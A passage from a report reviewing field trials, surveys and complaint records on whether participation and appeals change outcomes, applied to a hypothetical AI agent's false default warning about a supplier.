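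About 70 per cent of the users who faced the questions gave up on their appeals. More than nine in ten of the abusively worded appeals never reached moderators, who still granted roughly as many appeals as in the other group. The questions seem to have mostly deterred people whose appeals would have failed anyway.

Such a form can make an appeals process look more generous than it is. Suppose that 1,000 users in each group start an appeal and moderators grant 50 appeals per group. Under the normal process, moderators read all 1,000 appeals and grant 5 per cent. With the questions, 70 per cent of users give up, so moderators read only 300 appeals and grant about 17 per cent. Only the 70 per cent figure is real; the other numbers are invented. The success rate more than triples in this example, although the same number of users have their bans lifted.

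The number of successful appeals could also stay the same while different people succeed. Extra questions might discourage a user who has a good case but lacks time or writes poorly, and help another user explain what happened. The supplier's owner, busy trying to replace a lost order, could easily be one of those who give up.

A successful appeal does not always correct a mistake. In interviews, moderators said that appeals sometimes revealed their own errors, such as a joke they had missed. But they were more likely to lift a ban if the user apologised or put effort into the answer, and less likely if the user refused to accept having done wrong. This makes sense when the decision is about whom to trust in future, but it puts a wrongly banned user who insists on having broken no rule at a disadvantage to a rightly banned one who apologises. The workshop's owner, who has nothing to apologise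 for, would do better with a form that asks for a registration number.

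## Field trials that measured results as well as opinions

In most of the experiments described so far, no real decision depended on what people said, so researchers could measure opinions but not results. Field trials can measure both. Researchers randomly choose which villages, factories or clinics get a new form of participation, then compare the two groups on outcomes such as which road a village proposes, how much sulphur a factory emits and how many children die. None of the trials below involved AI agents. They are useful to an affected third party like the joinery workshop mainly because they show that participation changed results in some places and only opinions in others.

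### A village vote in Indonesia

*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) compared two ways of choosing projects in 49 Indonesian villages. A national programme, funded by a World Bank loan, paid for small works such as roads, irrigation and water supplies. Each year a village put forward two proposals, one from the village as a whole and one from its women. In 32 villages, meetings picked the proposals as usual. About 48 people attended a typical meeting, out of an average population of 2,200, and most were officials, neighbourhood heads or representatives of village groups. In the other 17 villages, all adults could vote on the general proposal, and women could also vote on the women's proposal. On average 807 people voted, or 79 per cent of those eligible.

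Villagers who could vote were much more satisfied with the programme and thought the choice of project fairer. According to *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods in Indonesia*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, they were 17 percentage points more likely to say they would contribute to the project, usually with labour. They were also 40 per cent more likely to know which general project the village had chosen and where it would go. Their ratings of Indonesia's president and their own village head did not change, so the vote had not simply improved their opinion of government.

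Yet the voting villages proposed the same types of general project as the other villages. Voting did change the women's proposals, making the project 14 percentage points more likely to go to the poorest hamlet in the village. But the types of project that women chose by vote were also closer to the preferences village leaders had reported to the researchers.

The programme's three stages help explain this odd combination. First, people at small meetings in each hamlet suggested projects. Then the village chose two proposals, and finally a forum of representatives from several villages decided which to fund. Olken's experiment changed only the second stage. Women in poorer hamlets could outvote richer hamlets and win a project for their own, but they chose from a list that local leaders, who had more influence in poorer hamlets, had done much to shape.

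Suppose the construction company in the supplier's case invited every firm in its supply chain to vote on how its AI agent should issue default warnings. If the company drafted all the options, the firms might choose between weekly and monthly warnings, but they could not vote for an agent that contacts the accused firm first, because the company had not offered that option.

The Indonesian vote decided which proposal went forward, so calling it placebo participation would be premature, even where the projects stayed the same. If meetings were already choosing what most villagers wanted, a fair vote would produce the same result. That is plausible, because J-PAL reports that the general proposals roughly matched men's stated preferences and the women's proposals matched women's. An unchanged result is therefore weak evidence that participation is empty. A better test is whose preferences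 prevail when participants and the usual decision-makers want different things. The location of the women's projects suggests that poorer women's preferences sometimes prevailed.

The choice of projects also seems unlikely to explain the greater satisfaction, which remained when Olken adjusted for project type and for how well the project matched each person's preferences. Lobbying did increase, but Olken found no systematic sign that village leaders had handed out favours to win votes, which would have been another possible explanation.

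The researchers asked villagers how satisfied they were after the village had chosen its proposals but before the forum had decided which ones to fund. The forum then funded 12 of the 49 general proposals and 11 of the 49 women's proposals. People in the voting villages were more likely to say that they would use the project and benefit from it, but about three-quarters of the proposed projects were not funded that year. Their offers of labour were also only promises. The trial is strong evidence that a vote can make a decision more acceptable, but it does not show whether anybody later got a better road or helped to mend one.

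### Complaints about Chinese factories

An experiment in China had almost the opposite strengths. The researchers could measure pollution every day, but nobody asked the people who complained whether they felt heard.

*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) starts with a government monitoring system that covers 24,620 large polluting plants. Meters at each plant record emissions hourly, and the results go to regulators and onto public websites alongside the legal limits. Even so, more than a third of the plants broke a limit at least once in 2019. Local environmental bureaus can fine a plant only after confirming the violation on site, and a large penalty also requires a warning, a month's grace and a second inspection.

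The plants that normally attract complaints are probably the worst polluters, so comparing them with other plants would reveal little about the effect of complaining. The researchers therefore assigned all the plants to groups at random before the experiment began. One plant in seven was in the control group and would receive no complaints from the researchers. After a violation, five in seven would receive private complaints and one in seven would receive public complaints.

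From May to December 2020, a program searched the previous day's readings for violations. Graduate students, who did not know which group a plant belonged to, then removed false alarms, such as odd readings after a plant had stopped production. Volunteers filed complaints about the confirmed violations. Private complaints went to the regulator by direct message, website or hotline, or to the plant by telephone. Public complaints were posts on Weibo, a social network similar to Twitter, that tagged the local bureau. Private and public complaints used much the same wording, and the volunteers filed at most one complaint a week about any plant.

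The table shows the results, relative to plants about which the volunteers did not complain. The daily rates are what the estimated reductions imply.

| | No complaint | Private complaint | Public complaint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance of a violation on a given day | 0.94% | 0.71% | 0.36% |
| Change in violations | | −24% | −62% |
| Change in sulphur dioxide concentration | | No reliable change | −12.2% |
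| Change in chemical oxygen demand (a measure of water pollution) | | No reliable change | −3.7% |

The figure for water pollution is less certain than the others. Almost all the fall in violations came from plants that had broken a limit in the weeks before the experiment. Many of them seem to have had an easy way to improve. On a few visits with inspectors, the researchers saw that large plants already owned the equipment they needed and sometimes switched it off to save energy. This fits the emissions data, because plants facing public complaints often dropped to less than 40 per cent of the limit rather than settling just under it.

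These figures measure how well complaints prevented later violations, not whether they repaired harm already done. The Chinese complaints stopped many later violations, but they could not remove smoke that had already been released, and nobody compensated the people who had breathed it. Their repair rate may have been zero. Prevention of this kind would not bring back the workshop's cancelled order.

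### Did the pollution go elsewhere?

A regulator with a limited number of inspectors might respond to complaints by neglecting the plants that drew none. Plants in the control group could then pollute more, and the experiment would look like a success even if the air were no cleaner overall.

To check for this, the researchers also varied how many plants in each city faced complaints. In a randomly chosen 60 per cent of cities, they assigned 95 per cent of plants to receive complaints after a violation, and in the rest, 70 per cent. If inspectors were abandoning the plants not assigned to receive complaints, those plants should have behaved worse in the 95 per cent cities, where complaints would take up more of the inspectors' time.

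There is good evidence that the complaints did not just move pollution around. Control plants broke the limits about equally often in the cities with more complaints and the cities with fewer, and plants that faced complaints may even have broken them less often where complaints were more common. Air-quality stations that the plants could not influence recorded about 3.5 per cent less sulphur dioxide in the cities with more complaints. That estimate is noisy, and every city had some complaints, so the comparison is between cities with many complaints and cities with even more.

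The result may not hold for an operator's complaints desk. Buntaine and colleagues concluded that Chinese regulators lacked the motive to enforce the limits more than they lacked the means. A credit manager who can investigate only ten complaints a week has limited capacity, so investigating one supplier's complaint could delay another's. An operator could test for this in the same way, by varying how many of its suppliers receive help with complaining and checking what happens to the others.

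### Why public complaints worked better

When a complaint changes a result, it is usually hard to tell whether information or pressure caused the change, because a person who complains loudly also supplies facts. The Chinese experiment separates the two unusually well. Regulators already had the readings before any volunteer wrote to them, and private messages described the violation as fully as public posts did. The extra effect of going public therefore cannot have come from better evidence about the smoke.

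The researchers then tested the effect of publicity alone. They hired a promotion company to add about ten "likes" and "shares" to a random half of the public posts, which otherwise received fewer than one on average. Regulators were about 40 per cent more likely to reply to the promoted posts, wrote replies twice as long, and were nearly 65 per cent more likely to show that they had inspected the plant. Plants were also less likely to commit another violation if the post about their first one had been promoted.

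Officials told the researchers that their superiors wanted economic growth but that a protest could end a career. A public complaint was therefore a sign that tolerating the plant might put their careers at risk. So even pressure conveys information about how angry people are and who else is watching. Bureau chiefs in the later years of their terms, when promotion was closer, responded more strongly to public complaints. This fits the explanation, but the researchers could not randomly assign how far along the chiefs were in their terms.

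Some of the private messages threatened to take the matter to a higher level of government or to the newspapers, but neither threat reliably made regulators do more. This result fits less neatly with the others. Perhaps officials discount threats and respond only when they can see that others are watching. Yet the private complaints reduced violations by about a quarter with hardly any publicity. They may have reminded officials of a reading they had overlooked or persuaded them that somebody cared. Telephoning the plant seemed to work about as well as privately contacting the regulator, though plant managers may have responded partly because they knew a regulator could step in.

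Reply rates were a poor guide to results. The 2,941 complaints received 1,161 formal responses, or about 39 per cent overall, but regulators answered only about 16 per cent of the ordinary public posts and, going by the estimated increase, about 22 per cent of the promoted ones. Private complaints must therefore have received replies more often, although they did less to reduce violations. The plants that kept offending differed between the groups, so comparing these rates isn't a fair test of how willingly officials answer each kind of complaint. Still, a survey of complainants might have favoured the less effective private channel. Similarly, an operator's reply rate doesn't show how many warnings it has withdrawn.

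### Two generations of health trials in Uganda

The Chinese volunteers complained to an authority that could punish the offender. In Uganda, researchers tested whether ordinary people could improve their local clinics without any power to punish, and got very different results ten years apart.

The first trial began in 2004 with 50 rural clinics, where staff were often absent and patients waited for more than two hours. Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson published its early results in 2009. At half of the clinics, local organisations held one meeting with residents of the surrounding communities, one with staff, and one where both groups wrote an action plan together. They also handed out report cards comparing each clinic's performance with other clinics' and with national standards.

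J-PAL's *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda* reports that after a year, staff absences had fallen by 13 percentage points, from 47 per cent, and deaths among children under five were a third lower than in the comparison communities. In *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring*, Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson (2017) put the early fall in deaths at 26 per cent and found that under-five mortality was still 23 per cent lower after more than four years, with little further help from the researchers.

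A separate trial with 25 clinics tested the meetings without the report cards, which were the expensive part. Just as many residents came, and they agreed on just as many actions, but the quality of care did not improve and health improved hardly at all. The action plans may explain why. Communities with report cards wrote plans about absent staff, opening hours and waiting times, which the clinic could do something about. Communities without them mostly asked the government or charities for more money and medicine. Residents could see that the clinic was bad, but without figures they could not easily tell how much the staff were to blame.

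Only 13 clinics held the meetings in this trial, so it could easily have missed a moderate fall in deaths, and the researchers had not designed it for a direct comparison with the first. But its action plans are a useful clue for recognising participation that changes nothing. If the construction company invited suppliers to a meeting about its AI agent without showing them the agent's error records, they could complain about the slow replies and rude emails they see, but they would not know to ask why the agent matches firms by name.

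Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) then repeated the original programme, including its report cards, as closely as they could in a larger trial that began in 2014 (*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*). They compared 187 health centres and interviewed 7,288 households. Twenty months after the meetings, residents were no more likely to monitor staff or put pressure on them, and they didn't use the centres more. Their children were no healthier and no less likely to die.

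| | Meetings with report cards, from 2004 | Meetings alone, from 2007 | Meetings with report cards, from 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health centres | 50 | 25 | 187 |
| Quality of care | Improved | No clear change | Improved slightly |
| Use of the centre | Rose | No clear change | No change |
| Child deaths | Fell | No clear change | No change |

Care did improve slightly in the later trial. Centres were about 6 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs, and patients were slightly more likely to be examined in private and to have the diagnosis explained. Patients were also somewhat more satisfied. Raffler and colleagues consider whether taking part had pleased people regardless of the care they received, as it had in the Indonesian villages. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because fewer than a fifth of the households had heard of the meetings. The rest must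 have been reacting to what happened at the centre.

Raffler and colleagues emphasise changes in Uganda to explain why the same programme saved lives in one decade and not in the next. About 117 of every 1,000 children born there died before the age of five in 2004, compared with 59 in 2014. Getting more sick children to a clinic can save many lives where few of them see a nurse, but an improvement of the same size is harder to achieve once most of them already go. Raffler and colleagues compared six similar trials in five countries and found that the effects were broadly stronger where child mortality had been higher. Within their own trial, deaths did fall around the centres that had started with the highest child mortality. This evidence is suggestive, since they had many subgroups to look at and the six trials differed in other ways.

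They also point out that residents had no way to punish a bad nurse, so they had little reason to spend time monitoring one. This helps explain why nobody applied pressure in 2014, but it cannot explain the difference between the trials, because residents had no such power in 2004 either, and the committees that were supposed to oversee the clinics could not discipline staff. Chance may explain part of the difference. A trial with 25 treated clinics is more likely than a large one to exaggerate an effect, although the gains lasted four years, which makes it hard to attribute them entirely to luck.

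Another finding is consistent with the evidence from China. The programme's effect on the quality of care was nearly twice as large where local government health officials came to the meetings. Unlike the residents, these officials could reprimand staff. But they chose which meetings to attend, and may have gone where staff were already keen to improve.

### Rivers and factory floors

In the Chinese factory experiment, the regulator could already look up everything in the complaints. A river may be polluted where the government has no meter, so citizens can give it new information. In *Citizen Monitoring of Waterways Decreases Pollution in China by Supporting Government Action and Oversight* (2021), Buntaine, Zhang and Hunnicutt reported that monitoring by citizens reduced pollution. As the title indicates, the citizens helped a government that could act. The workshop's owner could supply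 evidence in a similar way, but many people can see a polluted river and have a reason to watch it, while only one firm has much reason to check whether the warning about the workshop is true.

The last way being heard can change results is through cooperation, which matters most where people work together. *Having a Voice in Your Group*, by the psychologists Sherry Wu and Elizabeth Levy Paluck, describes a trial with 65 groups of workers in a Chinese factory. For six weeks, supervisors in about half of the groups stepped aside for a twenty-minute weekly meeting while the workers discussed problems, ideas and goals. The other groups kept their usual meetings. Workers with the new meetings became about 10 per cent more productive, and fewer of them left the factory. The productivity gain lasted for weeks after the meetings stopped.

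This matches the finding from the student scheduling experiment, but on a larger scale and with real jobs. A manager might also want higher output for their own reasons. Higher output does not show that the factory fixed any of the problems the workers raised, and the meetings encouraged workers to set goals, which could raise output by itself. An operator cannot expect to recover the cost of its complaints desk through higher output, since outsiders like the workshop do not work for the operator.

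### Evidence, sanctions and publicity when an AI agent is at fault

The clearest improvements for outsiders came in the Chinese factory experiment, where anyone could verify a violation, an authority could punish it, and other people could see the complaint. The experiment randomized only publicity. The importance of the other two conditions is an inference from comparing trials of different problems in different countries. The first Ugandan trial is an exception, because residents had performance data but no power to punish anyone.

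An agent's errors are sometimes as easy to verify as a plant's emissions, for example when two registration numbers do not match. But somebody has to compare the numbers, because the agent's log alone would look the same whether the warning was true or false. Even the Chinese meters needed human checking, and the students confirmed only 5,366 of the 12,596 violations in the raw data. When an agent makes a judgment, such as ranking the workshop ninth among ten suppliers, there may be no legal limit or registration number to check it against.

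The Chinese readings were also public. Volunteers could find violations on a website and complain about them, so no case was missed just because neighbours had not noticed the smoke. Operators of AI agents do not publish the agents' logs, which may contain other firms' finances. An independent auditor with access to the logs could look for violations and file complaints without making the contents public. Until someone has that access, complaints will come mainly from people who happen to learn of a violation.

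Sanctions depend on who regulates the operator. If the false warning broke a rule that a public authority enforces, the workshop would be in a similar position to the Chinese volunteers. If not, it has to ask the construction company to correct its own mistake, much as Ugandan residents had to appeal to the staff they were complaining about. That may still work when the correction is easy. Polluting plants could often comply by switching on equipment they already owned, and the company could withdraw one warning with four emails. Changing how the agent identifies firms would take more work, and a polite request from one supplier is less likely to achieve it.

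Publicity is the hardest of the three to transfer. Chinese officials feared unrest, whereas a construction company fears losing customers, few of whom have heard of the workshop. The workshop's owner, unlike the volunteers, could also be harmed by posting. A post that says "this company's AI agent falsely reported that we defaulted on a loan" would tell many more people about the reported default, and some of them would remember only that. A public count of unresolved complaints that named the operator but not the complainants would avoid this problem, though no trial has tested whether a count has the same effect as an angry post.

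The researchers paid for the extra publicity, and a firm that really has defaulted could also buy publicity. In the Chinese experiment, the students had checked every violation before a volunteer posted about it, so the extra publicity could not help an unfounded complaint.

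## Surveys and pooled studies of fairness, legitimacy and participation

Randomised trials of participation are rare and expensive, so most evidence about fairness outside the laboratory comes from surveys. Researchers ask people how an authority treated them, what they think of it and whether they obey it, and look for links between the answers. A meta-analysis pools many such studies into a single estimate. These studies cover far more people and countries than the field trials, but researchers did not assign how people were treated, so most of the links have more than one possible explanation.

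### From fair treatment to compliance

In 1990 Tom Tyler, who had developed group-value theory with Lind, published an influential book about why people obey the law. He argued that people who think the police and courts treat them fairly come to see these authorities as legitimate, and then cooperate and obey more from a sense of obligation than from fear of punishment.

Walters and Bolger (2018), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, pooled 64 studies of the links between perceived fairness, legitimacy and compliance, with 112,313 participants. Most of the studies measured legitimacy by asking people how strongly they agreed with statements about their duty to obey the law and their trust in the police or courts. The questions about fairness covered respect, neutrality and the chance to take part. Researchers measured compliance either by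 behaviour, such as recent offences, or by people's stated intentions.

These questions are poorly suited to affected third parties. The joinery workshop has no duty to obey the construction company, and it cannot disobey a warning sent to somebody else. The closest it could come to complying would be not contesting the warning. A survey of suppliers would have to ask whether the company is entitled to circulate warnings about them.

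Survey questions can also mix up the fairness of a procedure with the fairness of its result. Folger and Konovsky (1989), in *Effects of Procedural and Distributive Justice on Reactions to Pay Raise Decisions*, criticised an earlier survey of over 2,000 federal employees for this. One of its measures of fair procedure asked employees whether their last performance rating was about what it should have been. Folger and Konovsky instead asked 217 factory employees specific questions, such as whether their supervisor had let them give their side and whether they could appeal against the size of a raise. The fairness of the raise better predicted satisfaction with pay, while the fairness of the procedure better predicted trust in the supervisor. If the same holds for suppliers, an operator that asks whether they trust it will learn more about how fair they find its procedures than about how fair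 they find its results.

The table shows the average correlations that Walters and Bolger found. Longitudinal studies follow the same people over time.

| Link | All studies | Longitudinal studies only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perceived fairness and legitimacy | 0.47 (86 samples) | 0.37 (7 samples) |
| Legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 (55 samples) | 0.23 (7 samples) |
| Perceived fairness and compliance | 0.10 (56 samples) | 0.06 (8 samples) |

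Perceived fairness and legitimacy share about 22 per cent of their variation (the square of their average correlation), compared with only 1 per cent for perceived fairness and compliance. The correlation between fairness and legitimacy varied widely across samples, from about zero among 103 Slovenian prisoners to 0.77 among 337 American adults.

In the longitudinal studies, fairness was reliably linked with compliance only through legitimacy. Walters and Bolger estimate the link from fairness to legitimacy at 0.32 and the link from legitimacy to compliance at 0.22. Multiplying the two shows that, even if both links are causal, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived fairness would increase compliance by only 0.07 standard deviations. An effect of that size might matter to a police force that deals with millions of people, but it would not be noticeable in a single dispute.

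### Which comes first?

Causation could also run in the opposite direction. People who already respect the police may interpret an ambiguous encounter generously, and people who break the law may resent both the police and the way officers treat them. Walters found some evidence of this in an earlier study of young men with long records of delinquency. Their belief in the law's legitimacy at 18 predicted how fair they thought its procedures were at 19, but how fair they thought the procedures were at 18 did not predict their belief in its legitimacy at 19.

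Scholars have argued for decades about whether fair procedures make people more willing to accept unpopular decisions. In 1991 Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski claimed that fair procedures had this effect indirectly for Supreme Court rulings, and James Gibson questioned their causal account. *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* reports that neither side had conclusive evidence and uses an experiment instead. Walters and Bolger record a correlation of just 0.08 between fairness and legitimacy in that paper's sample of 150 adults.

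The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep renewed the objection in 2017, challenging the widely held view that research had shown that fair treatment by the police makes people more law-abiding and so reduces crime. Trinkner and colleagues (2019) responded in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory* by placing an experiment inside a longitudinal survey. Because they already knew what participants thought of the police, they could examine how far those attitudes influenced judgments of an officer's conduct in an invented encounter.

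A year later, in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) reached much the same conclusion about crime as before. But they found encouraging evidence that training changes officers' attitudes and that some forms of community policing improve citizens' opinions of the police. They now recommend valuing fair treatment for its own sake and expecting only modest effects on compliance.

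Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Procedural justice and police legitimacy*, reviewed evaluations of police programmes in which officers tried to talk with citizens more fairly. According to Walters and Bolger's summary, the programmes improved perceived fairness, satisfaction, and a combined measure of compliance and cooperation, but not legitimacy. Fair treatment may therefore change behaviour in some way other than the one Tyler proposed, or the questions about legitimacy may be too general to detect the effect of one conversation.

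### A good result makes a procedure look fair

Suppose the construction company handles 100 complaints in the same way, upholds half of them and then surveys everyone who complained. The people who won say the procedure was fair and they accept the decision, while the people who lost say it was unfair and they don't accept the decision. The survey will show a strong link between perceived fairness and acceptance, even though everyone went through the same procedure.

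The political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues designed experiments in Sweden to separate the effects of a decision's procedure from those of its result. *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness and political support*, which borrows much of their design, reports their main conclusion that people's acceptance of a policy depends much more on whether they like it than on procedural fairness. In some of the 27 main experiments by Esaiasson's team, participants read about a proposal, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. The researchers varied both the decision and whether experts, elected politicians or citizens in a referendum had made it. In others, they gave school classes about $290 each and let them choose, using a randomly selected procedure, whether to donate it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a party.

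Getting the result they wanted consistently affected people's acceptance of a decision about twice as much as the procedure did. It also made the procedure seem fairer in 25 of the 27 experiments, whereas the procedure reliably affected perceived fairness in only 19. The researchers then asked 1,001 Swedish adults about a local ban on begging, then a current political issue. Whether citizens or the local council had made the decision did not reliably affect acceptance.

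In nearly all of these experiments, people who perceived more fairness were also more accepting of the decision, as Tyler's theory predicts. But an authority controls only its procedures, and people's judgments of fairness depend heavily on the result. The survey experiments in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* similarly found that people considered a decision much more acceptable when it went their way.

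Defenders of procedural fairness can reply that a single decision is the wrong test because fair procedures may build trust over many decisions, which the Swedish researchers accept is possible. The researchers also studied policies that affect everybody, and they mostly compared democratic procedures with each other, which meant that few participants had to choose between being heard and being ignored. The workshop's complaint is more like an individual application for a building permit, so the Swedish results apply more directly to a general question, such as how much evidence the company should need before it sends a warning.

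Esaiasson and co-authors found that politicians gained more acceptance by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion. This worked only if people believed the politicians had paid attention, and those who disliked the decision seldom believed it. An operator that overlooks this limit might conclude that explaining its warnings is more worthwhile than correcting them.

### Fairness after a bad result

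*An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) examined 45 samples from courtrooms, workplaces and laboratories. It found that the fairness of a procedure affected people's reactions much more when they got a bad result than when they got a good one. People who got both a bad result and an unfair procedure reacted worst. On average, though, results may matter more than procedures.

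In one of the reviewed experiments, Jerald Greenberg paid some participants less than their work deserved. He also varied how carefully the experimenter had measured the work and how considerately the experimenter treated participants. Participants then had a chance to steal money, and they stole most when both their pay and their treatment were unfair.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld consider several explanations. A bad result makes people look for someone to blame, and an unfair procedure lets them blame the authority. An unfair procedure also makes it easy to imagine how things would have gone if the authority had behaved properly. Self-interested people may accept one loss if a fair procedure leads them to expect better results later. Group-value theory suggests that respect reassures people who doubt their standing after a loss. The workshop may never deal with the construction company again,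 so it has little reason to be reassured in either of these last two ways.

Judgments about oneself sometimes followed the opposite pattern, perhaps because a loser cannot blame a fair procedure. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not pool the results because the studies measured things as different as theft and loyalty to an employer. Their review therefore gives the direction of the effect but no average size. Their detailed list also includes only studies that found a significant interaction between procedure and result. But their conclusion fits the later creativity contest and name vote, where having a say mattered most to the losers.

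A considerate procedure therefore has most effect on the people whose complaints an operator rejects, whether or not it was right to reject them.

### Participation in 305 environmental decisions

None of these studies shows whether participation leads to better decisions. Researchers have written hundreds of case studies on that question, especially about environmental policy, but the studies are hard to compare. *Learning in participatory environmental governance* (Newig, Jager and colleagues, 2019) describes how coders read 307 published cases from Western democracies and scored each on many variables, including how intensively people communicated, how much power participants had over the decision and how widely the process represented different groups. The coders also scored the environmental standard of the resulting plan, permit or agreement.

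The group's main analysis covered 305 of the cases. More communication, more participant power over the decision and broader representation were each associated with stronger environmental provisions, even after the researchers adjusted for what the government agency in charge had wanted. Power over the decision was the most consistent predictor. More communication was associated with stronger protection of nature but not of human health. Processes whose participants held greener views also produced greener decisions.

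In this report's terms, decision control was more reliably linked to results than voice. This fits the Indonesian village vote, which moved some women's projects to poorer hamlets. It also shows how much what counts as a better result depends on who takes part, because participants with power may simply get more of what they want.

Newig and colleagues had expected learning to explain some of the benefit of participation. They measured whether participants exchanged arguments and gained knowledge, and whether the decision used new information. None of these reliably predicted stronger environmental provisions once the analysis included features of the process and its setting. This is some evidence against the idea that participation helps mainly by supplying information, though case studies may describe learning too vaguely for coders to score it well.

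The type of problem may also matter. In *Does participatory governance help address long-term environmental problems?*, Rose, Newig and Jager (2025) analysed 303 cases. For long-term problems, such as nuclear waste, they found that intensive deliberation was associated with better decisions, whereas the representation of environmental and economic interests made no difference. They found the reverse for short-term problems.

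All these results are correlations, and an agency that wants a strict plan may also be more willing to invite the public. The main analysis found that the correlations remained after adjusting for the agency's environmental goals, but an earlier paper by Kochskämper and Newig, from the same project, found that most of them largely disappeared. This difference suggests that the results depend heavily on the statistical model, particularly when coders have to infer an agency's goals from somebody else's account.

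The case studies may be unrepresentative, since researchers tend to write about processes that interest them. Newig and colleagues also could not exclude a halo effect, in which an author who admires a process describes both the participation and the decision too favourably. Adding more cases would not remove such a bias. The scores also describe what a plan or permit required, so a strict plan that nobody carried out would still count as a success. Similarly, an operator with a good written policy on correcting warnings would score well even if the timber merchant never received a correction.

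### Whose comments change government rules

Before a US federal agency issues a new rule, it usually has to publish a draft and invite comments. Anyone may comment, including people with no relationship to the agency, so the process resembles a complaint channel for outsiders more closely than an employee survey does. It also leaves a record, so researchers can compare the draft, the comments and the final rule.

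Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Comments from businesses influenced the final rules, but other comments did not. Businesses had more influence when they supplied a larger share of the comments. Inviting everyone to comment therefore did not give everyone an equal chance of changing the rules.

More recent research on the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, suggests the same. *Comments that Count* found that the agency was more likely to cite letters from publicly traded companies, and that these letters led to material changes. *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* concludes that participation alone does not amount to representation, although small investors influenced some rules. It adds that an agency may have good reasons for repeatedly siding with one group. For example, a company may know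 more than a private citizen about what a rule would cost. Comparing texts cannot show whether the agency was persuaded by evidence or yielded to influence.

Legal scholars disagree about why agencies respond to public comments. According to *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, earlier writers expected agencies to respond to useful information, while some later ones think that agencies respond mainly to commenters who might sue. If the later writers are right, the workshop's single letter would have little influence, however good its evidence was. Outsiders may have more influence when they comment together. The Niskanen Center, a policy institute, describes work by Maraam Dwidar, who found that agencies were especially likely to change rules in response to coalitions of different kinds of organisations.

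The effect of a comment also depends on what it asks for. Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, found that agencies made changes more than half the time when a comment asked only for clearer wording, but much less often when it asked for a change of substance. Agencies wrote their most detailed replies to comments about a rule's legal basis but rarely changed policy in response, so a detailed reply is poor evidence that a comment had any effect.

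A single acceptance rate can hide this pattern. If an agency receives 50 requests for clearer wording and 50 for a change of policy, and grants 30 of the first and 3 of the second, it can truthfully report acting on 33% of all requests. An operator could produce a similar figure by correcting misspelt names and addresses while leaving its default warnings in place.

Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, argues for tracking each command in a rule, because people have to obey the commands rather than the document as a whole. Much of the draft evidently changes, but counting changes can mislead because an agency may revise a rule for reasons unrelated to the comments. To find participation that changes nothing, researchers have to compare what each group requested, including the requests that the agency refused, with what it got.

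### When an operator does not need acceptance

Tyler's chain gives police forces a practical reason to treat people fairly, because officers cannot watch everyone and depend on citizens to obey the law and report crimes. Employers similarly depend on their staff to make an effort, and governments depend on people to pay taxes. The construction company does not depend on the workshop in this way. Its AI agent can keep sending warnings whether or not the workshop's owner thinks it has any right to.

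The company may still want to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, but that is mainly a reason to satisfy the large firms that could cause them. If it gave those firms most of its attention, its complaints channel would resemble the rulemaking process that Yackee and Yackee describe, which is open to everyone but responsive mainly to business.

The company does need the four partner firms to believe its warnings, since a warning that nobody trusts is useless. This is a better incentive to correct mistakes than the workshop's goodwill. But it works only if the partners find out that a warning was false, and the company can keep their trust for a while by not telling them.

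The workshop's owner may also be hard to win over. Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008) argue in *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions* that people's reactions to an authority from outside their group depend heavily on whether they expect it to be biased. A supplier could reasonably expect a company to side with its own agent. An operator that measured success by whether outsiders accepted its decisions might then decide that their complaints were not worth the effort. Yet a prompt correction would restore the workshop's credit whatever its owner thought of the company.

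*The limits of procedural justice* objects on moral grounds to judging fair treatment by the compliance it produces. Even if a tactic makes people more compliant, its defenders still have to show that using it is right. Surveys of acceptance cannot show an AI agent's operator whether a tactic is right.

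## Records of complaint and appeal systems in use

Some complaint systems keep records of how often complaints change decisions, which surveys of whether people accept a decision can't show. These records cover at least some of the steps between a wrongful decision and a remedy. American health insurers have some of the most complete records because they must report their refusals and appeals to the government. Social media platforms' records are patchier, and development banks' are worse still. But the people who complain to development banks are the most like the joinery workshop's owner, since they are outsiders harmed by something they did not commission.

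### Refused treatment in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme for older and disabled people. In 2024, about 33 million of them were in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. Insurers receive a fixed payment per member, so they can increase their profit by paying for less care. Nearly all members need the insurer's advance approval for some services, such as chemotherapy or a stay in a nursing facility, and insurers sometimes use AI to review the requests. If the insurer refuses, the patient or doctor can appeal.

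The figures in the table come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis of the insurers' reports by the health policy organisation KFF. The last two numbers are calculated from its percentages.

| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decisions | 52.8 million | |
| Refused, fully or partly | 4.1 million | 7.7% |
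| Appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% |
| Reversed, fully or partly | about 380,000 | 80.7% |

Insurers reversed about 9 per cent of their refusals, or 0.7 per cent of all their decisions, and approved the treatment in those cases. Their reports don't record whether approval came in time to help, and KFF warns that the delay may have harmed some patients.

An insurer can reverse very few of its refusals even when a high share of appeals succeed. At Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, 51 per cent of appeals succeeded, but patients appealed only 1.6 per cent of refusals, so the insurer reversed fewer than one refusal in a hundred. Government-run Medicare requires advance approval for only a few services, and its 2022 figures show that one service can have a higher success rate on appeal than another but a smaller share of refusals reversed.

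| Service | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
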